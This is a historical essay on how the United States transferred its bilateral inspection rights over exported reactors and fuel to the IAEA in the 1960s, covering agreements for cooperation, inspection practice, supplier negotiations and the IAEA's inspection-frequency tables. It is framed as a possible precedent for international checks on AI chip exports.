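# How the United States handed its nuclear inspection rights to the IAEA in the 1960s, and whether AI compute agreements could follow

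## American reactors abroad and the inspectors who came with them

From 1955 the United States supplied other countries with nuclear reactors and fuel on condition that American officials could visit to check that nobody was using them for military purposes. From 1963 it handed most of this inspection work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had begun work in 1957. It did this through contracts between the United States, the country with the reactor, and the IAEA. Governments may face a comparable choice over advanced AI chips. The United States exports these under agreements and licences that can let it check where the chips are or who uses them, and an international body might one day take over those checks.

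### Why civil fuel needs watching

Reactors and atomic bombs use the same reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share to the few per cent that most power reactors need, or to the much higher level needed for a bomb, typically around 90 per cent. Nearly all the rest of the uranium is uranium-238, which turns into plutonium when it absorbs neutrons inside a running reactor. Plutonium can also be used in bombs, and a chemical plant can separate it from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing.

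The American export programme involved both materials. In a paper of February 1965, staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the programme, noted that research reactors often burned highly enriched fuel that was itself suitable for weapons. Power reactors used less enriched fuel but made large amounts of plutonium. The paper appears in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's hearings volume *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965). Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, told the committee that the Yankee power station, a reactor with a heat output of 600 megawatts, could produce more than 100 kilograms of plutonium a year.

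The AEC staff defined safeguards as a system of controls that detects any diversion of peaceful nuclear material or equipment to a military purpose. Inspectors could not stop a government determined to divert material. They could only make it more likely to be caught, and the staff conceded that whether this would deter anyone was "a political question". At a reactor, a government could cheat by removing fuel that the supplier had sent. It could also put undeclared uranium into the core, where the reactor would turn it into plutonium. The staff called this a diversion of neutrons.

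The AEC already kept close accounts of nuclear material at home, but its domestic system only had to catch one or two dishonest employees. Abroad, the state itself might divert material, with the help of the plant's managers and entire workforce. Such a state would presumably falsify its records, so they were of little use until someone inspected the plant. Disarmament studies had estimated that even an elaborate system with many inspectors could at best account for material to within 2 or 3 per cent. For Yankee's output, that margin is at least two or three kilograms of plutonium a year.

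### Atoms for Peace and the Act of 1954

American planners at first doubted inspection altogether. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a US government study of 1946, held that a ban on atomic energy enforced by "an army of inspectors" would "provide no security". It proposed instead that an international authority own the world's fissile material. Soon after, the Baruch plan also called for the authority to own and operate at least all the critical plants. Other governments did not accept the plan. Britain and the Soviet Union went on to build weapons, and experts turned to a more limited form of control, in which national operators would keep running their plants while outsiders checked what became of the material.

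In *Atoms for Peace*, his address to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would store the material and allot it to agriculture, medicine and above all electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world", leaving less for bombs. The contributions would be small at first, and Eisenhower considered it a great virtue of the plan that it could start without a complete system of worldwide inspection, on which the powers had never agreed.

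American reactor exports went ahead before the bank had the Soviet cooperation and treaty it needed. Their legal basis was the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Congress passed as *Public Law 703* (1954). Under sections 103 and 104, the AEC could license a reactor export only under an "agreement for cooperation", a bilateral treaty that had to meet the minimum requirements in section 123. The agreement had to state the terms, duration and scope of the cooperation. The other country had to guarantee that it would maintain the agreement's safeguards, would not use the material for atomic weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose, and would not pass the material on without authority. The President then had to determine in writing that the agreement would promote the common defence and security and pose no unreasonable risk to them. Finally, the agreement had to be before Congress's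 Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for thirty days, although section 123 required no vote.

Section 123 refers to safeguards "as set forth in the agreement for cooperation" but does not mention inspectors, so what American officials could see in a foreign plant depended on what the United States negotiated with each country.

### What an agreement let Washington do

The earliest agreements, from 1955, covered only research reactors and small amounts of uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, so the United States asked only for the right to observe the reactors and their fuel from time to time. The AEC staff thought this was enough, since the low enrichment was itself much of the safeguard. Power reactors, however, would produce plutonium in bulk. From 1956 the United States therefore wrote much broader rights into its comprehensive agreements, years before most of the large reactors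 existed. The staff reasoned that if the rights were broad enough, the techniques could be worked out later.

Japan went through both stages. It signed a first agreement in November 1955 and replaced it on 16 June 1958 with one that extended to power reactors and allowed it up to 2,700 kilograms of uranium-235 over ten years. Most of this could be enriched to 20 per cent at most, though the AEC could supply some at up to 90 per cent for a reactor that tested materials. Article IX, in "The World and Japan" Database's text of the *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958), gave Washington these rights:

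1. It could review the design of any reactor that it supplied or that would use its material, and of other equipment that the AEC judged relevant to safeguards.
2. It could require operating records and call for reports, so as to account for the material.
3. It could have Japan deposit surplus plutonium or enriched uranium, which no civil project was using, in storage of the AEC's choosing.
4. It could name inspectors, after consulting Tokyo, who had access to "all places and data necessary to account for" the material and could take their own measurements. Either government could ask for Japanese officials to go with them.
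5. If Japan broke the terms and did not put matters right within a reasonable time, it could suspend or end the agreement and demand its materials and equipment back.

A sixth right, to consult on health and safety, had no bearing on diversion.

These rights followed the material. If Japan put uranium from elsewhere into an American reactor, Article IX also covered the resulting plutonium and whatever Japan later made with it. The AEC staff called this principle "pursuit". Article VII added commercial controls. Japan could hold no more American enriched uranium than its reactors needed to be fully loaded and run continuously. It could reprocess American fuel only at plants that the AEC ran or found acceptable, and the United States had first option on any plutonium beyond Japan's peaceful needs. But the United States could not stop Japan from using its own plutonium for peaceful purposes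 under safeguards.

The agreement did not cover any reactor that Japan built and fuelled without American help, so American inspectors had no right to visit one. The sanction was also weaker than it looks on paper, since no supplier can easily remove a radioactive core from an unwilling country. Its force presumably came from the United States' ability to withhold the next delivery of fuel.

### One inspection, step by step

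The AEC described a typical inspection for the committee in July 1965. It warned that practice varied, and most of the sites its inspectors had seen were research reactors and the fuel plants that served them. The AEC planned its visits six months at a time. How often it inspected a site depended on the type of plant, the kind and amount of nuclear material there, and whether the country owned a reprocessing plant.

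Before a visit, the inspectors compared the country's periodic reports on its stock of material with the AEC's own records and listed every difference to settle on site. They paid particular attention to reported losses. Fuel fabrication and chemical processing always lose some uranium, so an inflated loss figure could hide theft, and the inspectors checked each figure against past losses in similar processes. The American embassy usually notified the host government of the visit and the proposed itinerary about three weeks ahead.

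Once in the country, the inspectors visited the agency responsible for the agreement and reviewed its central records, if it kept any. At each plant they compared the site's own books with the national records and the AEC's. They then counted the fresh fuel elements in storage, the rods or plates that hold the uranium, and matched serial numbers wherever the shipping papers gave them. They also scanned selected elements with a portable gamma-ray spectrometer. Uranium-235 gives off characteristic gamma rays as it decays, so the inspectors could estimate how much was present by comparing the intensity of those rays with that from a sample of known content. The scan would probably have exposed a dummy element that a count might miss.

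Spent fuel was too radioactive to handle in this way. The inspectors counted the elements in the storage pool and looked for Cerenkov radiation, the blue glow typical of fuel that has been in a working reactor. Where they could, they had an element raised towards the surface and watched the radiation reading rise. These checks showed that the objects in the pool had probably been in a reactor core, but did not measure the uranium or plutonium inside.

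The core of a running reactor was harder still to check, because the inspectors could not usually measure its contents directly. They read the power meter, and could calculate the power independently from the cooling water's flow rate and its inlet and outlet temperatures. They reviewed strip-chart recordings for selected periods and compared the positions of the control rods, which regulate the reaction, with past experience. Sometimes they had operators swap fuel elements and observed how the rod positions changed. Pool-type research reactors were easier, since an inspector could look down through the water and count the fuel elements.

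In laboratories and fuel plants, where uranium also came as powder, metal or solution, the inspectors weighed it and took samples back to AEC laboratories for analysis. At research sites, they finished by reviewing the experiments in detail to make sure none served a military purpose. The most exact check came after they had left, when a plant in the United States, or a safeguarded one overseas, reprocessed the spent fuel and obtained a complete analysis of its contents.

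These safeguards were fairly strict for a small research reactor. Its fuel was easy to count, and removing any significant amount would often stop it from working. Three weeks' notice mattered less there than it would at a large power station. The visits the AEC described included no seals or other physical security measures to cover the months in between. The AEC staff admitted that they had comparatively little experience of safeguarding anything except reactors. They worried more about fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants, because material there is loose and easy to carry.

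### The IAEA's Statute and its three routes to safeguards

While Washington was signing bilateral agreements, diplomats were turning Eisenhower's proposal into the IAEA's Statute. In *Atoms for Peace*, a *Michigan Law Review* article, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) report that eighty-two states attended the conference that settled the text and seventy signed it on 26 October 1956. It entered into force on 29 July 1957, according to the ratification dates in the United Nations Treaty Series (1957). The Statute created a Board of Governors, an executive body of member states, and a staff under a Director General who may not take instructions from any government.

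Article III of the IAEA Statute provides for safeguards in three cases. The agency applies them to materials and equipment that it supplies or that members supply at its request. It may also apply them to a bilateral arrangement if the parties ask, or to any of a state's nuclear activities if that state alone asks, even without a supply deal.

Eisenhower's bank would have made the agency's own assistance the main route to IAEA inspection, but that never came about. Fischer, who had helped negotiate the Statute, wrote in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) that by 1958 politics had already made some of the agency's main tasks impracticable. In April 1965 Seaborg could name only five countries that had received American items through IAEA projects: Finland, Mexico, Yugoslavia, Pakistan and the Congo. The AEC staff thought the agency was unlikely ever to become a major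 supplier. The United States had supplied reactors abroad under bilateral agreements, so the natural way to bring them under IAEA inspection was for Washington and the host government to request it together.

The agency's powers under Article XII would have looked familiar to a host government. They include design review, records, reports, a say over reprocessing, the deposit of surplus material, and inspectors whom the agency names after consulting the state. The AEC staff described the rights in the American agreements and the Statute as almost identically worded, which is true of the structure but slightly overstates the similarity on access. The Statute gives inspectors access "at all times" and lets them question anyone whose job involves the safeguarded items, but the Japanese agreement contains neither phrase.

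The two systems differed more in enforcement. Under the Japanese agreement, the United States decided for itself whether there had been a breach and acted on it alone. IAEA inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. The Statute also divides the cost of safeguards among all members, after deducting whatever the parties to a bilateral deal agree to pay.

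Seaborg told the committee in 1965 that bilateral inspection had been "an interim measure", adopted so that Atoms for Peace could start without undue delay. The dates he gave support this. The IAEA came into existence nearly four years after Eisenhower's speech and took another three to write its first safeguards rules, so an exporter that insisted on international inspection would have shipped nothing until about 1961. The older texts also support his account, which matters because officials were by then handing the work over and had reason to describe it as temporary all along. Article IX of the 1958 agreement grants the American rights "except to the extent" that the two governments replace them with IAEA safeguards.

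## The American decision to give up bilateral inspection

Japan's agreement was one of many that allowed for international inspectors. Seaborg told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that as early as 1956 the United States had written into its bilateral agreements "a provision for consultation on turning over the safeguards" to an international agency, which did not yet exist. The clause required the two governments only to consult, so they could decide to keep the American inspectors without violating it.

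American officials at the time cared more about having some kind of inspection than about who carried it out. *Negotiating Verification* (Roehrlich 2018) describes closed talks in Geneva in August 1955, where American and Soviet scientists discussed how to detect diversion. Isidor Rabi, the physicist who led the American delegation, wanted a working system of control before the United States built reactors abroad, and thought that either Washington or the future IAEA could run it. In a report from about the same time, the State Department admitted that the United States had not considered what would happen to the plutonium its reactors produced overseas.

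The United States transferred no inspection rights under the clause for seven years, partly because the IAEA had no inspection rules before January 1961. Other suppliers were also a problem, because a country that insisted on inspecting its exports could lose business to one that did not.

### The search for a common front

A Canadian negotiation had already shown that buyers regarded inspection as a drawback. In the spring of 1957, France was willing to accept Canadian controls on a purchase of natural uranium, but only at a price below Canada's asking price for uranium without controls. Canada refused.

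From 26 February to 3 March 1959, officials from Australia, Britain, Canada, South Africa and the United States met in London to look for a common policy. Their secret summary, *Five-Power Discussions* (1959), called for a "common front" in which every Western supplier applied the same standard of safeguards. They thought the countries that inspected would otherwise be at a political and commercial disadvantage. They also wanted the Soviet Union to apply comparable safeguards if it began to export on a significant scale outside its bloc. Each of the five reserved the right to reconsider whether to apply safeguards to its own exports if the West could not form a common front. These conclusions did not bind their governments, but they suggest that American inspection was less secure than the treaties made it look.

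The officials drew up a list of "trigger" items, which a supplier should export only under an agreement with safeguards. The list covered natural uranium, including ores with more than 0.05 per cent uranium, fissile material in any form, reactors, and enrichment plants. Manufacturers shipped reactors in parts, most of them standard components, so governments would have to make sure that nobody avoided the rule by selling a whole reactor piece by piece. Safeguards also applied to some services, so if a country sent its own uranium abroad to be made into fuel or reprocessed, the uranium would come back under safeguards.

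South Africa and Canada had reservations about what belonged on the list. South Africa planned to produce heavy water and would not agree to list it until it knew the attitude of other actual or likely producers, including Norway, India and Egypt. Heavy water is a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down, and it allows a reactor to run on natural uranium with less fuel than any other moderator requires. Canada reserved its position on the sale of reactor designs. An industrialised country with its own uranium could buy the drawings, build the reactor itself and escape inspection. The British and American officials answered that controlling exports of information was impracticable.

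The five could not agree on an exemption for small samples either. Canada and the United States proposed that suppliers could sell a country up to 250 pounds of natural uranium at a time without safeguards. They assumed eight potential suppliers, whose combined sales to that country could reach ten short tons. An alternative formula capped the total at seven short tons, the minimum needed to fuel a natural-uranium reactor, and used a central register to track sales. Under the Canadian and American proposal, a buyer could over time have collected more than a reactor load, with only its promise not to use the uranium as reactor fuel as protection.

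The largest gap was in Europe. The five planned to approach France first, and then the rest of Euratom, the atomic energy community that France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had formed. But Euratom had its own control system, and the London officials accepted that only this system could cover exports to its members. Roehrlich notes that Western European governments preferred this "self-inspection" to inspection by the IAEA. The five could ask only that Euratom's standards be compatible with the agency's. Suppliers also disagreed about how intrusive inspection should be, and they took some time to agree on a position that took international opinion into account.

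Supplier countries had not all adopted IAEA safeguards by 1965. Seaborg reported recent discussions on whether other suppliers could place their future exports under IAEA safeguards "wherever practicable". The State Department was still talking to Euratom about keeping Euratom and IAEA safeguards compatible. Britain had moved further than most and had just transferred to the IAEA the safeguards in its agreement with Japan.

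The London officials found it easier to agree on who should inspect. They wanted an international authority to do it whenever possible, and this would be the IAEA except where a regional body such as Euratom already had the task. They also drafted a model article as an alternative to the clause in most American, British and Canadian agreements that gave the supplier the right to impose safeguards. It would have worked as follows:

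1. The supplier and the recipient would conclude an arrangement with the international authority within a fixed number of months after delivery.
2. The authority would then have inspection rights much like those in the IAEA's Statute.
3. If the two governments could not agree on the arrangement in time, the supplier could suspend or cancel deliveries and demand the return of everything it had sent.
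4. The supplier would have the same right if the authority found that the material was furthering a military purpose.

This went well beyond the 1956 promise to consult, because a recipient that stalled could now lose its fuel. Under the article, the international authority would determine whether the recipient had broken its commitments but leave the decision to cut off fuel to the supplier.

### The public case and the private one

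When Seaborg explained the transfers to Congress in April 1965, he argued that international safeguards would bring uniform inspection standards and methods, and that a multilateral system would be more efficient and objective than a bilateral one. He also said that no country, including the United States, could by itself provide assurance against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that nuclear materials and knowledge were becoming available from a growing number of sources. In the long run, he added, international control would contribute to a broader system of arms limitation or disarmament.

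The 1959 summary, *Five-Power Discussions*, is a useful check on this account because the officials who wrote it were not trying to persuade Congress. It recommends international administration for uniform standards, economy and "most probably political acceptability". The first two closely match Seaborg's reasons, and Japan shows why they mattered. Japan had American reactors and fuel, and in 1965 it also started up a large British power reactor. Under the bilateral system, the United States and Britain would each have sent inspectors to account for their own exports. Once both had transferred their rights to the IAEA, one inspectorate could follow all of this material by the same rules.

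The United States would also save money because others would share the cost. The London officials wanted the IAEA to pay for checking and auditing reports, although they thought suppliers might have to reimburse the cost of inspections. In 1965 the agency was paying for all of this, and the United States contributed about 32 per cent of its regular budget. Washington was therefore moving from paying for its own inspections to paying about a third of the cost of the IAEA's. The sums were still small, but some members of the agency already considered the burden unfair.

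Seaborg's claim about objectivity has less support in the private record. The London officials were more concerned with how inspection would look to the countries being inspected. They advised governments to present safeguards as "a joint duty of supplier and recipient" rather than something the supplier imposed. An international inspector would suit that presentation better than an American one. But they expected some recipients to prefer bilateral inspection, particularly where it was already in force, and were willing to let them keep it if the standards were compatible. By the early 1960s many states had misgivings about IAEA inspectors, so the gain in political acceptability was at best uncertain.

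Commercial interest was a stronger motive than Seaborg's list suggests. He told the committee that every supplier had to require safeguards, but gave the spread of weapons as the reason. In London, officials had also worried about losing sales and giving the Soviet Union an advantage in the Cold War. These concerns did not necessarily conflict, because if a buyer could get an uninspected reactor elsewhere, the United States would lose the order and nobody would monitor the plutonium.

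The two accounts are consistent on disarmament, although the private one was more modest. The London officials wrote that they wanted "to buy time" until East and West could agree on something better, perhaps control over all production of fissile material. They said they were not seeking a foolproof system. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001) similarly concludes that, across the period as a whole, decision makers knew their compromises could damage the control system but believed an imperfect one was better than none.

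### Smyth's committee and the argument over pressure

The Kennedy administration made the old option its policy. Henry Smyth, a physicist who became the American representative to the IAEA, wrote a study of the agency that reached Secretary of State Dean Rusk in September 1961. An advisory committee under Smyth then reviewed American policy towards the agency and reported on 19 May 1962. This "Smyth Report" is a different document from his better-known 1945 account of the wartime bomb project.

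Gorove notes in *Transferring U.S. Bilateral Safeguards to the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the expected transfers had failed to happen for many years, and that the first came only some time after the report with the committee's recommendations became public. The timing suggests that the report helped, but it cannot have been the only cause. The agency's first safeguards rules, adopted in January 1961, had also given the United States its first common international standard for making transfers.

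The administration still had to decide how hard to push other countries to accept IAEA inspection. Many of those with American reactors had doubts about the agency's inspectors, and India had objected to its safeguards from the start. The United States could try to persuade these governments, or it could use its position as their supplier to force them to accept. Force would probably work faster, since a research reactor is of little use without fuel. But the suppliers' common front was incomplete, and a country the United States turned away might find another seller with easier terms. The United States also needed goodwill at the IAEA, where it still had to persuade other members to extend the inspection rules to large reactors.

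Officials argued about this from 1961 to 1963. In November 1962 Charles Thomas, who handled atomic energy affairs at the State Department, wrote a memorandum on a proposed decision. Smyth sent his own memorandum the same month to Seaborg and to two senior State Department officials, Harlan Cleveland and Ragnar Rollefson. Seaborg wrote to Rusk on 21 December. On 16 January 1963 Cleveland and Rollefson sent an action memorandum on the matter to Alexis Johnson, the deputy under secretary of state. The administration decided that it would generally try to persuade hesitant states to accept the IAEA.

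The first transfer, with Japan, followed in September 1963. Gorove expected more transfers as other agreements came up for renewal, because the United States would "throw its full weight of persuasion into the balance". The United States had leverage because it could refuse to renew. A recipient could hold it to an agreement's terms while the agreement was in force, but could not oblige it to sign another.

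### Transfer at renewal

By 1965 the policy was that the IAEA should take over the administration of safeguards when an agreement for cooperation expired or the parties amended it. Seaborg applied this policy to Indonesia, which had a small American research reactor with a heat output of 250 kilowatts and about 3 kilograms of uranium-235. Indonesia's relations with Washington were so poor that Senator Albert Gore, the subcommittee's chairman, mentioned forecasts of a diplomatic break. American inspectors were nevertheless well received in January 1965 and accounted for all the material. Seaborg told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Indonesia was complying fully with the bilateral safeguards, but that if it wanted to renew the agreement, the United States would "require" it, like every other partner, to transfer them to the IAEA.

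"Require" overstates a policy that relied on persuasion. The rule combined requirement and persuasion by leaving existing agreements alone and attaching the condition to new ones. American negotiators could put pressure on a government by offering only short extensions until it agreed.

Because the rule also covered amendments, Washington had more occasions to raise the transfer of safeguards to the IAEA. The early agreements were narrow, and recipients often needed changes as their programmes developed. Brazil signed its agreement in 1955 and had amended it four times by 1964. In 1965 it wanted uranium enriched to 93 per cent for its research reactor at São Paulo, but the existing agreement allowed only 20 per cent. The replacement agreement permitted the higher enrichment, strengthened the safeguards and provided for their transfer to the IAEA. South Korea's amendment of the same year extended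 its agreement for ten years, allowed it to buy fuel as well as lease it, and committed both governments to promptly ask the IAEA to take over the safeguards.

In April 1965 Seaborg listed twenty countries that had agreed to IAEA safeguards on American supplies. Twelve had concluded trilateral agreements, and five had received their supplies through IAEA projects. The other three, Brazil, India and Israel, had accepted the principle but had not yet completed a transfer.

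As a side effect, the rule made much depend on expiry dates that governments did not always meet. Brazil's agreement was due to lapse on 2 August 1965. Only days before, its foreign ministry decided that the new text had to go to the Brazilian congress. The two governments exchanged notes to keep the old safeguards and guarantees in effect, and the United States planned no new deliveries in the meantime.

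Chet Holifield, the joint committee's chairman, objected to running the programme on "emergency, patchwork notes and letters". He wanted officials to submit renewals two or three months before the old agreements expired. He pointed out that international inspectors would have to rely on the authority in these same bilateral agreements. A lapse in an agreement could therefore interrupt the IAEA's powers as well.

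### Fuel from Washington, inspectors from Vienna

The transfer applied only to inspection. Thomas told the committee that the supply of fuel and equipment could stay bilateral or move to the IAEA, whichever the recipient preferred. Israel, for example, had planned to obtain its fuel through the agency but changed its mind in December 1964.

Representative William Bates asked why the United States kept its bilateral agreements, arguing that if it sold only through the IAEA, every buyer would automatically have to accept the agency's safeguards. Smyth replied that selling through the agency involved more red tape, and that the United States could also make safeguards compulsory by writing them into its own agreements. Bates's plan was simpler in principle and closer to Eisenhower's original idea of an agency that supplied nuclear material itself, but it would have made the spread of inspection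 depend on the IAEA becoming a major supplier, which the AEC staff did not expect. Separating inspection from supply allowed the United States to place reactors under IAEA inspection without waiting for the agency to develop its own fuel sales.

The separation also made the change easier for recipients to accept. They could keep their contracts with American companies and their direct access to the AEC's enriched uranium, and only the inspectors would change. The United States kept its customers and the influence that came with them. Seaborg thought this influence was valuable for non-proliferation because safeguards came with every American reactor or fuel supply a country chose, and he considered it fortunate that American technology attracted so many buyers. If Washington had handed its supply role to the IAEA, it would have lost the means of persuading countries to accept the agency's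 inspectors.

The United States would give up some information about the reactors it supplied. Under the bilateral system, AEC inspectors reported to their own government. Representative Melvin Price asked whether Washington would still receive complete reports once the IAEA took over, and Thomas said this was "not the intention". Many IAEA members had worried that inspection might serve as a cover for commercial espionage, so the agency restricted the findings to staff who needed them and to the Board of Governors. The Board would receive only what it needed for its own work, and the United States, as a permanent member, would see whatever the Board saw. Thomas assured the committee that if inspectors found a violation, the Board would hear about it in the greatest detail.

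## The common inspection rules that had to come first

When the IAEA began work in 1957, it had the legal power to inspect but no agreed way of using it. The AEC staff told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the rights in the agency's Statute were broad enough for virtually any conceivable safeguards system. A government with a reactor could not tell from the Statute whether inspectors would come once a year or live at the plant. The countries most likely to face inspection therefore wanted a fairly detailed definition of what the agency would do.

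The Board of Governors also needed written rules so that it would not have to work out the terms of each safeguards agreement from scratch. It needed them to decide on transfers too. When two governments asked the IAEA to take over the safeguards in a bilateral agreement, the agency would do so only if those safeguards were consistent with its own procedures, and it had no such procedures before 1961.

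The rules took legal effect only when a state signed an agreement that incorporated them.

### Small reactors first

Talks with other members convinced the United States that they would never approve a single complex system for every kind of nuclear plant, so it decided to seek approval for one part at a time, as the need arose. Rules for small reactors came first. Most of the reactors Americans had supplied abroad were small, so this limited set of rules was enough to begin transfers.

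The Board sent a draft to the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, in April 1960, as the IAEA's *Agency Safeguards* (1960) records. It approved the final text on 31 January 1961, over the objections of the Soviet bloc and others. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/26, covered reactors with a heat output below 100 thermal megawatts, the material they used or produced, and small research facilities. Under these rules, the agency would:

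1. examine and approve the design of a plant, to make sure that it served no military purpose and that inspectors could do their work there;
2. agree with the state on a system of operating and accounting records, which the state had to keep for at least two years;
3. receive routine reports, normally twice a year, and special reports within 48 hours if material went missing or an accident occurred;
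4. send inspectors to audit the records, measure and sample the material, and test the plant's instruments.

This was close to what American inspectors already did, but with one large gap. INFCIRC/26 covered only the "first generation" of produced material. If a reactor turned safeguarded uranium into plutonium, the agency would follow that plutonium, but not any further plutonium the state made by using it as fuel. The American agreements covered the later material too, under the principle of pursuit. A country that moved from American to IAEA safeguards in 1961 would have come under weaker rules on this point.

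### The 200-gram criterion

The AEC staff recalled that one of the most contentious questions was how often inspectors could visit. They thought the thoroughness of each visit might matter as much, but governments had come to judge how intrusive a system was mainly by the frequency of visits. The United States broke the deadlock with a formula, developed with help from the Pacific Northwest Laboratories, that tied the number of visits to the amount of material a reactor could use or produce. The staff said the aim was to detect the diversion of 200 grams of fissionable material between inspections.

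The rule required only that inspections be frequent enough to keep the possible error in measuring the reactor's material between visits to no more than 200 grams of plutonium, or the equivalent in enriched uranium. The IAEA defined this error as one standard deviation. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, a plant at that limit that had diverted nothing would still appear to be at least 200 grams short about one time in six. A shortfall of 200 grams would therefore give an inspector a reason to look further, but would not prove diversion.

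The accompanying table allowed one routine inspection a year for a reactor that used or could produce between 1 and 5 kilograms, two for up to 10 kilograms, and one more for each further 5 kilograms, up to six at 30 kilograms. An error of 0.2 kilograms in 5 is 4 per cent, so the table seems to be based on the assumption that inspectors could measure a reactor's material to about that accuracy. This is slightly less accurate than the 2 or 3 per cent that disarmament studies had considered possible for an elaborate system.

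The top of the table matched the size limit in the rules. The IAEA's example of a reactor needing six inspections was a graphite-moderated power reactor of 100 thermal megawatts that ran on natural uranium. The number of inspections also depended on the fuel. A test reactor of 20 megawatts using 90 per cent enriched uranium ranked above a power station of 58 megawatts using 4.2 per cent enriched fuel, because the test reactor's fuel was far closer to weapons material.

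### Choosing the inspectors

Governments also cared about who the inspectors would be. The Board dealt with this in a separate text, which it brought into effect on 29 June 1961. The text is the annex to the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961) and is known in later rules as the Inspectors Document.

Before assigning an inspector to a country, the Director General had to send the government the person's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and consult further if the government wished. The government had 30 days to say whether it accepted. It could also object at any later time, and the Director General then had to propose someone else. If a state kept refusing and the refusals threatened to impede inspections, the Director General could take the matter to the Board.

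A government could thus reject particular inspectors but could not openly use its veto to avoid inspection altogether. The AEC staff supported consultation as a way to exclude inspectors whose nationality might cast doubt on their objectivity, but insisted that no country was entitled to inspectors only from "its closest friends and allies". Representative Price mentioned Israeli press reports of a fear that unfriendly elements in the agency might try to embarrass Israel by proposing a series of inspectors it would have to refuse. Smyth replied that the agency first sounded governments out informally, hoping to avoid any formal objections.

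The Inspectors Document also entitled the state to at least a week's notice of a visit, with the inspectors' names, their arrival and departure times, and a list of what they wanted to see. A special inspection, which the agency could make after an incident, required only 24 hours' notice. The state could have its officials accompany the inspectors as long as the officials did not delay or impede them, and it could decide where the inspectors entered the country and how they travelled. Afterwards the agency had to inform the state of the results, and a state that disagreed could put its own report before the Board.

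The Inspectors Document repeated the Statute's promise of access "at all times" but gave every government a week to prepare for an inspection. That compromise was tolerable for a small research reactor but would be harder to defend at a large power station.

### The extension of 1964

With large power stations on the way, experts from eight countries met in Vienna in February 1963, under Gunnar Randers of Norway, to consider how the rules could cover reactors of 100 thermal megawatts or more. The IAEA reported that most of them agreed on new provisions and saw no need for extensive changes to the existing text. In June 1963 the Board provisionally approved their short addendum and, in the same series of meetings, approved the transfer of the safeguards in the American agreement with Japan. It gave the addendum final approval on 26 February 1964.

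The addendum, the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964), extended the old table upwards at the same rate. If the calculation gave more than twelve inspections a year, inspectors had access at all times. They could also visit large reactors under construction, and the agency could ask for up to four progress reports a year once the work was well advanced.

The addendum also closed the gap over later generations of material, at least for large reactors. Safeguards now applied to the plutonium from such a reactor and to every generation of material a state made with it.

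Another provision covered any reactor that was not itself under safeguards but burned some safeguarded fuel. If that fuel supplied up to 30 percent of the reactor's fissionable isotopes, safeguards would apply to at least the same percentage of the plutonium it produced. If the fuel supplied more than 30 percent, safeguards would apply to all the plutonium.

### INFCIRC/66 and its frequency table

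By 1964 the rules consisted of an original text, INFCIRC/26, and an addendum that had to be read with it, and many members found them unclear. INFCIRC/26 had also called for a review after two years. A working group rewrote the whole system between May 1964 and February 1965. It was open to the 23 countries that Smyth described, and at least 20 of them usually attended. The Board put the new text into effect on 28 September 1965 as INFCIRC/66, *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965)* (IAEA, 1965). Charles Thomas of the State Department called it fundamentally the same system with the ambiguities removed.

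That fairly describes the table, which now ran in one sequence from the smallest reactors to the largest. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed the table with its 1965 hearings. To use it, the agency took the largest of three figures: the material present at the reactor, including its core; the material fed into the reactor in a year; and the maximum amount of fissionable material the reactor could produce in a year.

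| Largest of the three figures (effective kilograms) | Maximum routine inspections a year |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 0 |
| More than 1, up to 5 | 1 |
| More than 5, up to 10 | 2 |
| More than 10, up to 15 | 3 |
| More than 15, up to 20 | 4 |
| More than 20, up to 25 | 5 |
| More than 25, up to 30 | 6 |
| More than 30, up to 35 | 7 |
| More than 35, up to 40 | 8 |
| More than 40, up to 45 | 9 |
| More than 45, up to 50 | 10 |
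| More than 50, up to 55 | 11 |
| More than 55, up to 60 | 12 |
| More than 60 | Right of access at all times |

An "effective kilogram" is a unit that puts different materials on one scale. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the formula is:

effective kilograms = weight of uranium in kilograms × (enrichment)²

Enrichment is written as a fraction, so 20 per cent is 0.2. Ten kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent count as 8.1 effective kilograms, but ten kilograms at 20 per cent count as only 0.4. Squaring the enrichment reduces the figure for less enriched uranium twice, once because it contains less uranium-235 and again because that uranium-235 is harder to turn into a weapon.

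Indonesia's 250-kilowatt research reactor is an example from the bottom of the table. If its fuel was 20 per cent enriched, the maximum the early American agreements allowed, it held 3 kilograms of uranium-235 in 15 kilograms of uranium. That counts as 15 × 0.2², or 0.6 effective kilograms. A reactor this small would produce very little plutonium, so the fuel gives the largest figure, and the table allows no routine inspections for that amount.

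If Indonesia had moved to the IAEA under these rules, it would have had to submit at least two reports a year, and the agency could have sent a special inspection if a report looked wrong. But the agency would have had no right to routine visits like the one American inspectors made in January 1965. The amount of uranium was small and, at 20 per cent, it would have needed further enrichment to make a practical bomb.

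Israel's 5-megawatt reactor at Nahal Soreq shows how much enrichment affected the number of inspections. The American agreement allowed Israel up to 10 kilograms of uranium-235. If the reactor held all of it in uranium enriched to 20 per cent, the fuel would count as 2 effective kilograms and allow one inspection a year. At 90 per cent, it would count as 9 and allow two.

The 600-megawatt Yankee power station was at the other end of the scale. It could produce more than 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, which counted as more than 100 effective kilograms. That alone put Yankee well above the threshold of 60, so inspectors had access at all times. Without that provision, one visit for every 5 kilograms would have meant at least 20 inspections a year.

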